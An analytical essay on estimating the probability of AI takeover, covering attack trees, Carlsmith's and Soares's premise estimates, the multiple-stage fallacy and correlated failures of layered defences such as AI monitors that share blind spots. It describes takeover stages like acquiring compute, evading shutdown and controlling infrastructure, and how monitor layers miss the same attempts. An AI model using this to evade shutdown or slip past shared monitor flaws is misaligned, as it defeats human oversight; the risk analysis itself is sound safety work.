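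If survival needs many things to go right, any one failure is enough for ruin. These failures form the branches of an OR, but they are failures by people, such as an organisation mistaking a fake solution for a real one, rather than routes through an AI's takeover plan. Someone could therefore accept the whole list and still think that a takeover needs compute, shutdown evasion and infrastructure.

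Any model can be reversed in this way. In an appendix, Carlsmith restated his six premises as six ways to avoid catastrophe, with probabilities of 35%, 20%, 60%, 35%, 60% and 5%. Catastrophe requires all six original premises to hold, which makes it an AND with a probability of 5%, so safety is an OR with a probability of 95%. Whether a model is called conjunctive or disjunctive is therefore a poor guide to how much danger it implies.

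The AND or OR label can also change with the number of AI projects considered. A single project may cause a disaster only if several things go wrong together, but when there are ten projects, a disaster from any one of them is enough. If each of the ten had an independent 5% chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance that at least one did would be about 40%.

Soares did not need an OR to reach a high number. In Soares (2021), *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, the figures are for a shorter version of Carlsmith's argument, with the same AND:

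| Premise | Carlsmith | Soares |
|---|---|---|
| People can build the relevant systems by 2070 | 65% | 85% |
| Safe systems are much harder to build than dangerous ones that look attractive | 35% | 95% |
| The dangerous systems disempower humanity | 20% | 95% |
| Product | 5% | 77% |

The largest disagreement is about the third premise. Replacing only Carlsmith's figure for that premise with Soares's raises the product to 22%. Replacing only the second figure gives 12%, and replacing only the first gives 6%. The overall estimate therefore depends heavily on whether dangerous systems would try to take over and whether they would win.

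In a comment on Soares's 2022 post, a forum user called titotal complained that the AI's victory over humanity was "not even stated as a premise", although the argument treated it as nearly certain. Rob Bensinger, who had helped edit the post, replied that human intelligence is poor compared with what is possible. One of Bensinger's examples was the game of Go, where the last professional victory over the best AI came only a year after the first AI victory over a professional.

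Go is limited evidence about seizing power stations, because it has fixed rules and a program can practise against itself any number of times. Bensinger called the Go example a strong hint and not a proof. The example is also an argument for high probabilities at every stage, which can make a takeover likely without relying on the weakest-link claim.

The premise is at least explicit in more recent arguments. The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?* lists the explicit premises of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky, and the first is that a superintelligent AI could destroy humanity if it wanted to. A review in Lawfare treats whether such an attempt would succeed as one of three questions the book leaves open.

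### What the top gate changes

With an AND at the root, the example tree's illustrative numbers give a 6.1% chance of takeover. If any of the seven steps were enough by itself, the chance would be

1 − (0.7 × 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.7 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.9) ≈ 0.797.

The gate also decides how much each precaution achieves.

| Steps the defender closes | AND at the root | Any step is enough |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.1% | 79.7% |
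| Both infrastructure steps | 0 | 71.8% |
| Both shutdown steps | 0 | 63.7% |
| All three compute steps | 0 | 59.7% |
| Everything except the 0.3 compute step | 0 | 30% |

The weakest-link claim seems to fit the right-hand column. Closing a whole stage there achieves little, and a defender who closes six steps out of seven still faces a 30% chance of losing. In the left-hand column, the defender can close any one stage and ignore the rest.

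The right-hand column implies that an AI has taken lasting control of the world as soon as it rents some servers, and it is hard to find anyone who believes that. The claim sounds more reasonable than that because "route" can mean two things.

### One open step or one open plan

The example tree can be written as one large OR of its twelve plans, each of which is an AND of three steps. Any attack tree can be rewritten this way, however many required stages it has. So the defender always has to stop every plan, because the attacker needs only one to work.

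If "one undefended route" means a complete plan in which every step is open, the weakest-link claim is correct for any tree, including the one that gives 6.1%. If it means one open step, nothing in the tree supports the claim. People can easily shift from the first meaning to the second, because examples of single weaknesses are easier to find than examples of complete open plans.

The difference is large for a careless defender who tries to close all seven steps but overlooks each one with some probability, independently of the others.

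| Chance of overlooking each step | At least one step is open | At least one complete plan is open |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 30% | 0.1% |
| 20% | 79% | 6% |
| 50% | 99% | 49% |

A defender with a 20% chance of overlooking each step will leave at least one gap about 80% of the time, but will leave the attacker a usable plan only about 6% of the time. The figures would be worse if the same blind spot hid several steps.

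The defender's odds would also be worse if each stage had many more routes. With a hundred routes to each of the three stages, a defender who overlooked only 5% of them would leave a complete plan open 98% of the time. In a tree that wide, the weakest-link claim is close to true even though every plan still has three stages. To stop an attacker, the defender needs a stage with few routes or a precaution that closes many routes at once.

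To stop every complete plan, the defender has to close every step in at least one blocking set. Someone who thinks takeover can be prevented therefore has to name a blocking set that people could really close. The claim that a superintelligence will always find a way requires an argument that every blocking set contains a step nobody can close. Pointing to one weakness, or to one strong defence on one route, isn't enough to establish either view.

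### Something that every plan needs

Whether one undefended route is enough depends on whether all the plans share a requirement that people can defend. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds (2026)* considers this for each stage of an attack that includes physical barriers. Its risk model keeps AND-gates only at chokepoints. Acquisition and delivery can each be achieved by several routes, so the model gives them OR-gates, because a single small probability for each would understate the attacker's chance of success. The remaining physical stages still keep the overall probability of success low, so AI could help a great deal with the stages that need only information without changing that probability much.

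Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) warn in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* against assuming that a factor is required in every pathway. If an analyst multiplies capability, autonomy, access and persistence, a zero for any one makes the risk zero. But an action taken once may have lasting effects after the AI has stopped running, and an AI without direct access to the outside world can still influence it through people who follow its advice. Blocking an essential step lowers the risk from one pathway, but the analyst still has to check the others.

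Luuk (2026), in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, proposes two requirements that might be hard to avoid: learning things that only experiments can teach, and getting permission or power to act. Luuk describes a fast takeover, one lasting from minutes to a couple of weeks, as an AND with an OR inside it:

- A superintelligent AI exists.
- It already knows enough, or it can learn the rest quickly.
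- It can quickly turn that knowledge into control.
- Its knowledge and control together are enough for a catastrophe.
- It misuses them quickly.

Greater intelligence helps an AI choose better experiments, but in Luuk's model it doesn't make each experiment any faster. Suppose an AI picks the best available idea with probability β and otherwise picks at random, and a fraction r of the ideas are any good. Each test then succeeds with probability

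β + (1 − β) × r.

If almost no ideas are good, r is close to zero, and an AI with β = 0.9 succeeds nearly nine times as often as one with β = 0.1. The ratio can't exceed nine, however hard the problem is. If half the ideas are good, the ratio is only about 1.7.

Luuk also simulated the search for new capabilities. A perfect chooser needed about 9 units of time when tests were quick, as they might be in software, and 902 when each test took a hundred times as long. Luuk then made the AI wait for authorisation at ten points. In the quick setting, the β = 0.9 AI had been 8.6 times as fast as the β = 0.1 AI, but with the waits it was only 2.8 times as fast. Its lead shrank because it wasted little time on bad ideas, so waiting took up most of its time.

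These results illustrate how valuable a shared requirement would be, but they can't establish that one exists, because no simulated AI could bypass the checkpoints. Luuk's conditions are also sufficient for a fast takeover but not necessary for takeover in general, since an AI that failed to gain control in two weeks might gain it in two years.

Soares takes the opposite view in comments on Carlsmith, arguing that the bottleneck for an AI is very probably thinking. An AI with an internet connection could earn money anonymously and hire people for physical work, and a deep enough understanding of biology would let it design microscopic machines that could kill everyone at once. On this view, the physical stages that look like chokepoints are easy for an intelligent enough AI.

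The disagreement depends on the role of extreme technological abilities. Carlsmith replied that advanced nanotechnology and biotechnology seem uniquely frightening, especially combined with almost unlimited hacking ability, and that without them, stories in which an AI wins through persuasion, economic success or captured conventional weapons "get harder to tell". Soares answered that a few extreme abilities of this kind were easily enough for the argument.

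So the argument that a takeover plan could have no defensible stage depends largely on technologies that do not exist yet. That is a reason to doubt it, but a weak one if the attacker is a superintelligence, which might invent things people have not thought of. Carlsmith also says that possibilities nobody can currently think of may be the largest source of danger.

### When one opening is enough

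The weakest-link claim would hold in its strong form if some plan had only one step. Luuk's "disaster waiting to happen" comes close: people have already built a system that can cause a catastrophe, and only a narrow authorisation check keeps the AI from using it. Suppose we add a one-step plan with a made-up 5% chance of success to the example tree, as an alternative to the three stages. The total rises from 6.1% to 10.8%, and closing the infrastructure stage completely now lowers it only to 5%. The defender would also have to find and close the single step in the added plan.

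The claim would also be stronger if the plans had no defensible stage in common. Sienicki and Sienicki describe a path to permanent disempowerment that doesn't involve an attack. People hand over important decisions to AI systems, gradually lose their influence over those decisions, and then lose any realistic way to take them back. An AI that benefited from this would still need hardware, but precautions against theft wouldn't help if the hardware's owners provided it willingly. So a stage can appear in every plan without any single defence working against all the plans.

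By definition, every plan for lasting control has to defeat people's later attempts to recover, whether it begins with a theft or a gradual handover. Defenders can prepare for this, for example by keeping the means to run essential services without the AI. But there may be hundreds of separate ways to prevent recovery, and naming them as one stage doesn't make that stage easy to defend.

A less demanding root can also help the attacker, but a more ambitious one sometimes shifts the balance towards the attacker. The Course Correct's *You don't understand the offense-defense balance* argues that the balance between attack and defence depends on what the attacker wants. In its invented war, the attacker must spend three times as much as the defender to seize half of a mountainous country, but only the same amount as the defender to seize all of it, because the defender's small population is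 then spread too thin. The analyst therefore has to work out the balance for each root separately.

An AI with a goal short of lasting control can usually skip some stages, such as infrastructure. Soares points out that an AI indifferent to humanity has more destructive actions to choose from than humanity's defenders, who have to stop it while keeping the world worth living in. This is a good argument about destruction, but it is weaker for control, because an AI that wants to keep what it takes can't destroy the power stations and factories it depends on.

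### The same saying in computer security

Security engineers have argued about a version of the weakest-link claim for decades. The usual saying is that defenders must remove every vulnerability, while attackers need to find only one. Groš (2021), in *Myths and Misconceptions about Attackers and Attacks*, traces the saying to 1990 and thinks Schneier probably popularized it in 1998, a year before his article on attack trees.

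Groš accepts that attackers have the advantage but calls the saying a misconception. One vulnerability may be enough to deface a website, but most serious attacks need several. Intruders who get into a network also know little about it at first, so they have to explore. The faster they explore, the more likely someone is to catch them.

Gaynor argues in *The worst truism in information security* that the saying is harmful because it makes any imperfect defense seem worthless. Engineers can isolate programs from one another so that an intruder has to combine several weaknesses, which replaces a single step in the attack tree with an AND node. They can also monitor the network, so that a single mistake can expose the intruder.

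Bejtlich (2009), in *Defender's Dilemma vs Intruder's Dilemma*, states this as a second saying: the defender needs to detect only one sign of the intruder to begin a response. An attack leaves more signs as it spreads. Bejtlich concedes that in most networks an intruder with a foothold can quickly reach everything else, and that detection depends on how much the defenders can see.

Detection also reduces the advantage of having many routes. In the example tree, an AI that tries all seven steps succeeds 6.1% of the time, more than three times as often as one that follows the best single plan. Suppose each step the AI tries has an independent 20% chance of exposing it, and exposure ends the attempt. Trying all seven at once then succeeds 1.3% of the time, and the best plan, which has only three steps, succeeds 0.9% of the time. If the chance of exposure is 40% per step, trying all seven succeeds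 less often than the best plan, 0.2% of the time compared with 0.4%.

A company that detects an intruder can usually disconnect some machines and call for help. People who detected an AI already running in many countries might have no comparable response. If exposure had no consequences, the AI's chance would go back to 6.1%. Gaynor's test for success is also harder to apply to takeover. Defenders of an ordinary system succeed if breaking in undetected costs more than the system's contents are worth, but an AI might value control of the world so highly that almost no expense would deter it.

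## When success at one stage predicts success at the next

The 6.1% figure for the example tree is based on the assumption that an AI's success at one stage is independent of its success at the others. This is implausible because the same AI attempts all three. An AI capable enough to acquire a large amount of hardware is probably also better than average at surviving shutdown. Its capability is a common cause, a single condition that makes several steps succeed together, and ignoring it can make the estimate far too low.

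### A strong AI or a weak one

Suppose nobody knows how capable the AI will be. There is a 20% chance that it is strong, in which case it has a 95% chance of passing each of three stages. Otherwise it is weak and has a 5% chance of passing each. The stages are independent for an AI of known strength. These numbers are invented, like those in the example tree.

Someone who estimates one stage at a time has to average over the two possibilities:

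(0.2 × 0.95) + (0.8 × 0.05) = 0.23.

That is the correct answer for any stage taken alone. Multiplying three of these answers gives 0.23³, or 1.2%. But the AI can't be strong at one stage and weak at the next, so the analyst has to multiply within each case first and average afterwards:

(0.2 × 0.95³) + (0.8 × 0.05³) ≈ 0.172.

The true chance is 17.2%, about fourteen times as high, even though nobody has misjudged a single stage.

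The difference arises because passing a stage is evidence that the AI is strong. Before the attempt, the chance that it is strong is 20%. Most AIs that pass the first stage are strong, so the chance rises to 83% after one pass and 99% after two. The AI's chance of passing therefore rises from 0.23 at the first stage to 0.79 at the second and 0.94 at the third. Multiplying these three numbers gives the correct probability of passing all three stages.

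The error grows with the number of stages. With ten stages instead of three, multiplying together a probability of 0.23 for each stage gives about one in 2.4 million, while the true figure is 12%. Requiring many stages therefore adds little protection if one underlying fact about the AI decides the outcome of most of them.

Now suppose the same three events are alternative routes, so that any one is enough. The OR formula gives 1 − 0.77³, or 54%, but the true figure is 31%. The common cause helps the defender here because the routes tend to fail together, which makes backup routes much less useful to the AI. If the AI fails on one route, it is probably weak, and its chance of succeeding on the next falls from 23% to about 6%.

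| | If the three events were independent | With the common cause |
|---|---|---|
| The AI needs all three | 1.2% | 17.2% |
| The AI needs any one | 54% | 31% |

Changing the AND to an OR makes success about 45 times as likely if the events are independent, but slightly less than twice as likely if they share the common cause.

The 17.2% is an average of two very different cases. A strong AI takes over 86% of the time, and a weak one about once in 8,000 attempts. Two people who agree on both rates could still reach very different totals if they disagree about how likely a strong AI is, and arguing about individual stages would not help them find that disagreement.

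Given the common cause, people who see an AI complete the first stage should raise their estimate of takeover from 17% to 75%. If the stages were independent, they should raise it only from 1.2% to 5.3%.

### How closely abilities rise together

Most current risk models treat their steps as independent. Jackson and colleagues think this is rarely justified. They expect an AI's capabilities to be highly correlated across the steps of a scenario. For example, an AI that is useful for creating malware is probably also useful for evading detection.

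Benchmark scores support this. Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many*, compared 96 configurations of leading models on twelve benchmarks. Every pair of benchmarks correlated positively, with an average rank correlation of 0.79 (1 would mean that two benchmarks ranked the models identically). One underlying dimension accounted for 79.4% of the variation in scores. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) found 75% for 156 models on ten benchmarks. Both studies used scores from the company Artificial Analysis, so they are not fully independent.

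Epoch AI's *Benchmark correlations*, which uses a different collection of scores, gives a median rank correlation of 0.73 between benchmarks. The median is almost as high, at 0.68, for benchmarks in different categories, such as mathematics and coding.

Much of this agreement comes from comparing old models with new ones. A model from 2025 beats one from 2019 at nearly everything, so most benchmarks that cover both will rank them the same way. Zhu found that release date explained about half of the variation in the leading factor. When Zhu removed the effect of date, that factor's share of the benchmarks' common variation fell from 74.5% to about 60%.

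Whether to remove the effect of date from the correlation depends on what the analyst already knows. An analyst who doesn't know whether an attempt would come from next year's model or one built a decade later should keep the whole correlation, because scores at different stages rise together as models improve. If the analyst is assessing a particular model and has its test results, they already know roughly how strong it is, so the remaining uncertainties at each stage will be less closely linked.

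Abilities can rise together without being identical. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) describes an analysis in which a second dimension distinguished models that were strong at coding but poor at vision and mathematics. Zhu also found that several factors predicted a model's scores on unseen benchmarks slightly better than a single factor did.

These benchmarks also differ greatly from the stages of a takeover. None measures whether an AI could outlast people trying to switch it off. METR found that AI agents in early 2026 were good at long software projects but much weaker at stealth and strategy, which suggests that an AI can have some of the relevant skills without the others. Scores may also correlate partly because the benchmarks resemble one another, a possibility that *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* treats as a weakness of current testing.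 So there is good evidence that success at one stage is not independent of success at another, but it doesn't show how strong the dependence is.

### Full dependence in the example tree

In the extreme case, any AI that can complete a hard step can also complete every easier one. Suppose we rank 100 possible AIs by strength but don't know which one will make the attempt. Only the strongest 30 can complete a step with a success probability of 0.3, only the strongest 20 can complete a step with a probability of 0.2, and only the strongest 10 can complete a step with a probability of 0.1.

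Extra routes then don't help. The second compute route works only for AIs that could already have used the first, so the probability of acquiring compute falls from 0.496 to 0.3. The probability of evading shutdown also falls to 0.3, and the probability of passing the infrastructure stage falls to 0.2. But the chance of takeover rises from 6.1% to 20%, because the strongest 20 AIs pass all three stages. The AIs ranked 21st to 30th acquire compute and evade shutdown, then fail at infrastructure.

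If any single step were enough for takeover, the strongest 30 AIs would succeed and the rest would fail. The probability of takeover would then be 30%, compared with 79.7% if the steps were independent.

The truth is probably somewhere in between. As a milder case, suppose there is a 50% chance that every step in the tree is 1.5 times as likely as stated, and a 50% chance that every step is half as likely as stated. The average probability of each step stays the same, but the steps now tend to succeed together.

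| | AND at the root | Any step is enough |
|---|---|---|
| Independent steps | 6.1% | 79.7% |
| Milder dependence | 8.8% | 72% |
| Full dependence | 20% | 30% |

Positive correlation raises the attacker's chance of success at AND-nodes and lowers it at OR-nodes. The example tree has both, and the two effects partly cancel. If only the routes within each stage depended on one another, the chance of takeover would fall to 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.2, or 1.8%. If only the stages depended on one another, it could rise as high as 28%, the probability of the hardest stage. An analyst who says that "the steps are correlated" therefore has to specify whether that means the stages or the routes within them.

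Correlation also makes the choice of gate at the root matter less. Replacing the AND with an OR makes takeover 13 times as likely if the steps are independent, but only one and a half times as likely if they are fully dependent. With full dependence, how strong the AI is matters more than whether takeover is conjunctive or disjunctive.

### The multiple-stage fallacy

Eliezer Yudkowsky's *The Multiple Stage Fallacy* describes the error of multiplying the probabilities of many stages and trusting the small number that results. His example is a forecast from August 2015, when the statistician Nate Silver gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination for president. Silver explained, in a passage reprinted in HotAir's *Donald Trump's six stages of doom* (2015), that assuming a 50% chance of surviving each of the six stages gives roughly this figure.

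By late March 2016, Trump had passed four of the six stages. Silver's figures implied a 25% chance that he would pass the last two, but Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy* reports that prediction markets gave him a 75% chance of the nomination.

Yudkowsky divides the fallacy into three parts:

- **Unconditional probabilities.** People estimate each later stage as the world looks today, when they should assume that every earlier stage has already succeeded.
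- **Missing alternatives.** There may be another way to reach the outcome, so some of the listed stages aren't really required.
- **Middling numbers.** People avoid probabilities close to 0 or 1, so a long enough list makes almost anything look unlikely. A sceptic with a motive will be tempted to lengthen the list.

The two-world model shows why unconditional probabilities lead to errors. In August 2015, it would have seemed strange for Trump to win the early states, and if he did, something had to explain the victories. Soares likewise argues in *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* that a world that gets through the first surprising stages probably contains "some underlying force driving a correlation between all the stages". For example, Trump might have been a much better campaigner than most experts thought.

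Knowing the rule isn't enough to follow it. Yudkowsky suspects that people who imagine a surprising success change their minds much less than people who see one. An expert might agree to assume that an AI has survived every attempt to switch it off, but still estimate its chance of controlling infrastructure with today's models in mind.

Leaving out an alternative route is a mistake about the tree's structure. Arbital notes that Trump never had to fight for the nomination at the party convention, the last of Silver's stages, because he had already won enough delegates. Yudkowsky doesn't think this omission played a critical part in Silver's error.

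Soares points out that someone who gives each of six steps a probability near 50%, to look reasonably uncertain, will get a combined probability near 1 in 64, or about 1.6%, whatever the subject.

Silver accepted part of the criticism. In an article quoted in MetaFilter's *We didn’t just get unlucky* (2016), he wrote that 2% had been too low, but that 10% or 15% would have been entirely appropriate. Those figures imply a chance of about 70% at each of six equally likely stages, instead of 50%. Business Insider's *NATE SILVER* reports that he mainly blamed the lack of a statistical model, and added that it is hard to judge a probability forecast from a single event. The nomination illustrates the fallacy, but one case can't show how often staged forecasts go wrong.

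### Why multiplying can still be right

There is nothing wrong with the multiplication itself. For any three events, independent or not,

P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B).

This is the chain rule, which extends the rule for two events and is always true. In the two-world model it gives 17.2%, because 0.79 and 0.94 are the probabilities of success given success at the earlier stages. The error came from using 0.23 for all three stages.

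Yudkowsky's most scathing example was Jeff Kaufman's estimate of the chance that cryonics (freezing people after death in the hope of reviving them later) would work. Kaufman made this defence in a reply appended to *The multiple stage fallacy*, explaining that each probability already assumed that nothing earlier had gone wrong. In *Multiple Stage Fallacy?*, he agreed that people can mislead themselves with this method but thought it was probably a good one in general.

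A commenter on Yudkowsky's post showed how hard it is to adjust the probabilities of later stages for success at earlier ones. By Kaufman's figures, there was only about a 3% chance that freezing someone and keeping them frozen would go well. If it did, one explanation would be that cryonics had become large and successful, which would also make somebody more likely to develop the technology for revival. To get the later probabilities right, Kaufman would have had to think of that explanation, and others like it, for each of many possible failures.

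Other commenters defended the method. One saw no particular evidence that the fallacy was common and worried more about people overconfident in badly thought-out models. Another quoted a former participant in a forecasting project, who said its best forecasters broke questions into stages all the time.

Refusing to split a claim up is also risky because it can hide how many things have to happen, Carlsmith warned in a comment on *Draft report on existential risk from power seeking AI*. Carlsmith gave Soares the example of a prediction that somebody will win the lottery and, shortly afterwards, be struck by lightning while a shark is eating them. Anyone who judged that prediction as a whole, without noticing how many unlikely events it contained, would overestimate its probability.

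It is less clear whether people who try to use conditional probabilities still end up with estimates that are too low. AronT argues in *Multiple stages of fallacy* (2023) that they do, with about 75% confidence. A real case reported in Carlsmith's *Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* (2023) seems to support this. Forecasters with strong records estimated the probability of each of the six premises of Carlsmith's argument. Their overall estimate for catastrophe was 1%, but multiplying the group's median for each premise gives only about 0.2%.

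That fivefold gap may have nothing to do with the fallacy, because the product of the medians generally differs from the median of the products. Suppose three forecasters each judge two premises. The first gives probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, the second gives 0.1 and 0.9, and the third gives 0.1 for both. Multiplying each forecaster's two probabilities gives 0.09, 0.09 and 0.01, with a median of 0.09. The median for each premise is 0.1, and multiplying those medians gives 0.01. The two results differ by a factor of nine, though no forecaster has made a mistake.

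The survey included a better check, a question about whether the answer forecasters got by multiplying differed from the probability they would have given directly, and in which direction. A forecaster who notices a large difference can go back and look for a stage that should have been easier once the earlier ones had succeeded.

### The same error with routes

The reverse of the multiple-stage fallacy is to list many overlapping routes to an outcome, which makes it look almost certain. Soares points out that someone who is "reasonably uncertain" about six alternatives will tend towards an overall probability of 63 in 64, or about 98%. Each individual estimate may look too modest to be worth challenging.

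The most common way to inflate such a list is to include overlapping routes. Suppose an analyst describes the example tree's best compute route in three slightly different ways and gives each version a probability of 0.3. The formula treats them as three independent routes, so the probability of acquiring compute rises from 0.496 to 0.753 and the chance of takeover from 6.1% to 9.3%. But if the three versions always succeed or fail together, the chance of takeover should still be 6.1%.

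Distinct routes can also be correlated, because success on all of them may depend on the same capability. In the two-world model, an AI with ten routes, each with a 23% chance of success, has a 52% chance of succeeding on at least one. Treating the routes as independent would give 93%. Someone who doubts that an AI could manage the first route often doubts that it will be that capable at all, and that doubt applies to the other nine.

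An analyst can make both errors about the same question. If catastrophe and survival each have six requirements, and the analyst gives every requirement a 50% chance, multiplying the chances puts both outcomes at 1.6%, even though the two probabilities should add up to 100%.

For this reason, Soares recommends listing the requirements for survival as well as those for takeover. He thinks Carlsmith's estimate is low partly because Carlsmith listed the requirements for takeover rather than survival. In Soares's illustration, humanity survives only if it has at least 20 years to prepare, the technical problem is fairly easy and the research culture is competent. Probabilities of 50%, 75% and 60% for these conditions give a 22.5% chance of survival. Carlsmith found the illustration helpful but replied that people might survive without all three. For instance, a competent research community might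 succeed in less than 20 years.

### Adding the common cause to the tree

An analyst could try to estimate how strongly each pair of steps is linked, but the number of pairs grows quickly with the number of steps. Jackson and colleagues note that five quantities make ten pairs and ten quantities make 45. The example tree's seven steps make 21 pairs, and even estimates for all of them wouldn't determine how likely three or more steps are to succeed together.

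Naming the cause is usually easier. Carlsmith suggests that when one factor drives several premises, a good argument should make that factor a separate premise, while still allowing for success without it. For Trump, this would mean estimating how likely he was to be a really effective campaigner, and then his chances if he was and if he wasn't. For the example tree, it would take 15 numbers: the probability that the AI is strong, plus two probabilities for every step, one for a strong AI and one for a weak AI.

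These numbers may be no easier to estimate. Jackson and colleagues warn that modelling dependence can add quantities so uncertain that they defeat the purpose. Suppose the chance of a strong AI is 0.4 instead of 0.2, but a strong AI has only a 50% chance at each stage, while a weak one still has 5%. Each stage is still 23% likely on its own, but the chance of passing all three is 5%, not 17.2%. If the stages were independent, it would be 1.2%. Experts could therefore agree on the chance of every stage and still leave the chance of passing all three uncertain by more than a factor of ten.

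An analyst can reduce this uncertainty by asking experts how likely an AI is to control infrastructure if it has already acquired compute and outlasted every attempt to shut it down, rather than how likely an AI is to control infrastructure in general. The expert should also describe such an AI before giving a number, so that the estimate takes into account the common cause of success at the different stages.

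Success at one stage can also make success at the next less likely, even if the AI's capability helps it at every stage. An AI that takes over a large amount of hardware may alert the owners, who will then try harder to switch it off. Suppose this lowers the probability of evading shutdown, given that the AI has acquired compute, from 0.44 to 0.2. If nothing else changes, the chance of takeover in the example tree falls from 6.1% to 2.8%.

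## When several defences fail together

The example tree gives each step a single probability, but that probability may depend on several defences. An AI trying to copy itself onto outside hardware might have to get past a program that blocks certain actions, then a second AI that looks for suspicious behaviour, then a person who reviews the second AI's reports. It succeeds only if every layer misses the attempt, so the layers form an AND-node beneath the step. Multiplying their miss rates gives the right probability only if the layers fail independently. If they share a flaw, the step is more likely to succeed than that calculation implies. Stages can be linked in a similar way, because the same capability can help an AI succeed at several of them.

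### Two layers

Suppose one layer misses a fraction p₁ of attempts and another misses p₂. The probability that both miss the same attempt is

P(both miss) = p₁p₂ + ρ × √(p₁(1 − p₁) × p₂(1 − p₂)),

where ρ is the correlation between their misses. The first term is the ordinary AND rule. The second is the extra overlap, which is zero for independent layers and positive for layers that tend to miss the same attempts. If each layer misses 10% and ρ is 0.3, they both miss 0.01 + (0.3 × 0.09) = 3.7% of attempts, nearly four times the 1% for independent layers.

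An analyst who doesn't know ρ can still set limits:

max(0, p₁ + p₂ − 1) ≤ P(both miss) ≤ min(p₁, p₂).

The rate at which two layers both miss an attempt can't exceed the better layer's own miss rate. It can be as low as zero unless the two miss rates add up to more than 100%. If each layer misses 60% of attempts, for example, both must miss at least 20%. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the example of error rates of 10% and 5%. The joint rate is 0.5% if the errors are independent but could be as high as 5%, so someone who knows both individual rates exactly could still be wrong about the joint rate by a factor of ten.

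### Three layers and a shared flaw

Suppose three layers of defence each miss 10% of attempts and all guard the infrastructure stage of the example tree, so the AI has to pass all three whichever route it takes.

| How the layers fail | All three miss | Chance of takeover |
|---|---|---|
| Independently | 0.1% | 0.006% |
| A tenth of each layer's failures are shared | 1.1% | 0.07% |
| Always together | 10% | 0.6% |

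The middle row uses the beta-factor model, which comes from reactor safety. The beta factor, β, is the probability that a common cause disables the other layers too when one layer fails, as Yang (2026) explains in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*. Here β is 0.1. The shared flaw therefore defeats all three layers in 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% of attempts, and each layer misses another 9% independently:

0.01 + 0.09³ ≈ 0.011.

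Nearly all of the 1.07% joint miss rate comes from the shared flaw. A fourth layer of the same kind would lower the joint rate only to 1.01%, and no number of extra layers could bring it below 1%. Halving every layer's miss rate would lower the joint rate to about 0.5%. Cutting β to 0.01 without changing the layers' miss rates would lower it to 0.2%.

The model is crude because it assumes that a shared flaw defeats every layer and never just two of them. It also needs a value for β. Reactor engineers can estimate β from records of equipment that failed together, but nobody has such records for defences against a takeover. The available evidence comes from software and from tests of AI models.

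### Programs written separately

One way to seek independence is to have separate teams write the same program, run all the versions and take a majority vote. Knight and Leveson (1986) tested this idea in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming*. Programmers at two universities, working without communicating, wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor at an incoming missile. Knight and Leveson then ran every version on one million random test cases.

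Each program was very reliable, but several failed on the same case significantly more often than independence would predict. The same team later traced most of the joint failures to a few kinds of mistake, mainly in the geometry. Supporters of the method criticised the experiment. *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* describes it as a test of one aspect of the method, the statistical independence of failures. The experiment is therefore good evidence against assuming independence, but it doesn't show that extra versions are useless.

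Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI coding agents in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*. They tested 48 programs, written in three programming languages by agents running models from several developers. At least two programs failed on 429 of the million cases, compared with about 115 expected if failures were independent. In 87 of the 158 pairs of faulty programs from different agents, both programs failed on exactly the same cases. Where the task called for the smallest circle containing three points, many programs made the same mistake of using the circle that passes through all three, which is sometimes larger.

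Voting still helped, cutting average failures from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group of three voting by majority. But one very bad program accounted for more than half of the single-program failures, and any two sound programs could outvote it. About a third of the groups still failed, an average of 416 times, close to the maximum of 419 for any group. Voting seems to have removed the mistakes that programs made separately but not the one they shared.

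These random tests hit the shared mistake about four times in 10,000, but an attacker who knew about the mistake could hit it every time.

### AI checkers that make the same mistakes

Developers already use AI models to check the work of other models. Even checkers from different companies may not be independent, because the companies train their models with similar methods and on similar data.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one collection of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. On another collection, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company agreed on wrong answers more often. So did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies and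 had different designs.

In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) also found that more capable models made more similar mistakes. They sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with others in its group from different developers, using a measure that corrects for the agreement two accurate models would reach anyway. Harder questions didn't seem to explain much of the trend.

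The research also found that AI judges favour models that make mistakes like their own. One judge from the Qwen family marked a small Qwen model 71% correct and a larger Llama model 67% correct, although the Llama model scored 51% on the multiple-choice version of the test and the Qwen model scored 41%. The models in both studies are now old, but if the trend has continued, newer ones share more blind spots.

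Kim and colleagues measured how often two models agree when both are wrong, but a defender needs to know how often two monitors will both miss an attack. If monitors can answer only "safe" or "unsafe", two that are wrong about the same action always agree, because there is only one wrong answer.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, counted joint errors directly. Nine models from seven families judged how pairs of sentences were related, such as whether one followed from the other. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, when independent judges would all have been wrong on fewer than one. If k judges have an average error correlation of ρ, the panel carries roughly as much information as

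k / (1 + (k − 1) × ρ)

independent votes. Here the correlation was 0.39, so nine judges were worth about 2.2 votes, and even an unlimited number would be worth only about 2.6. The correct answer was whatever most of 100 people had chosen, so some of the shared "errors" may have been reasonable readings of ambiguous sentences.

Gorbett and colleagues tested whether mixing model families reduces joint errors. They had fifteen models from five families judge the same claims, and counted how often two models both accepted a false one. They read each judgement from the model's internal activity, using two kinds of simple classifier called probes.

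| | Same family | Different families |
|---|---|---|
| First probe: error correlation | 0.36 | 0.26 |
| First probe: both accept a false claim | 9.8% | 8.9% |
| Second probe: error correlation | 0.42 | 0.35 |
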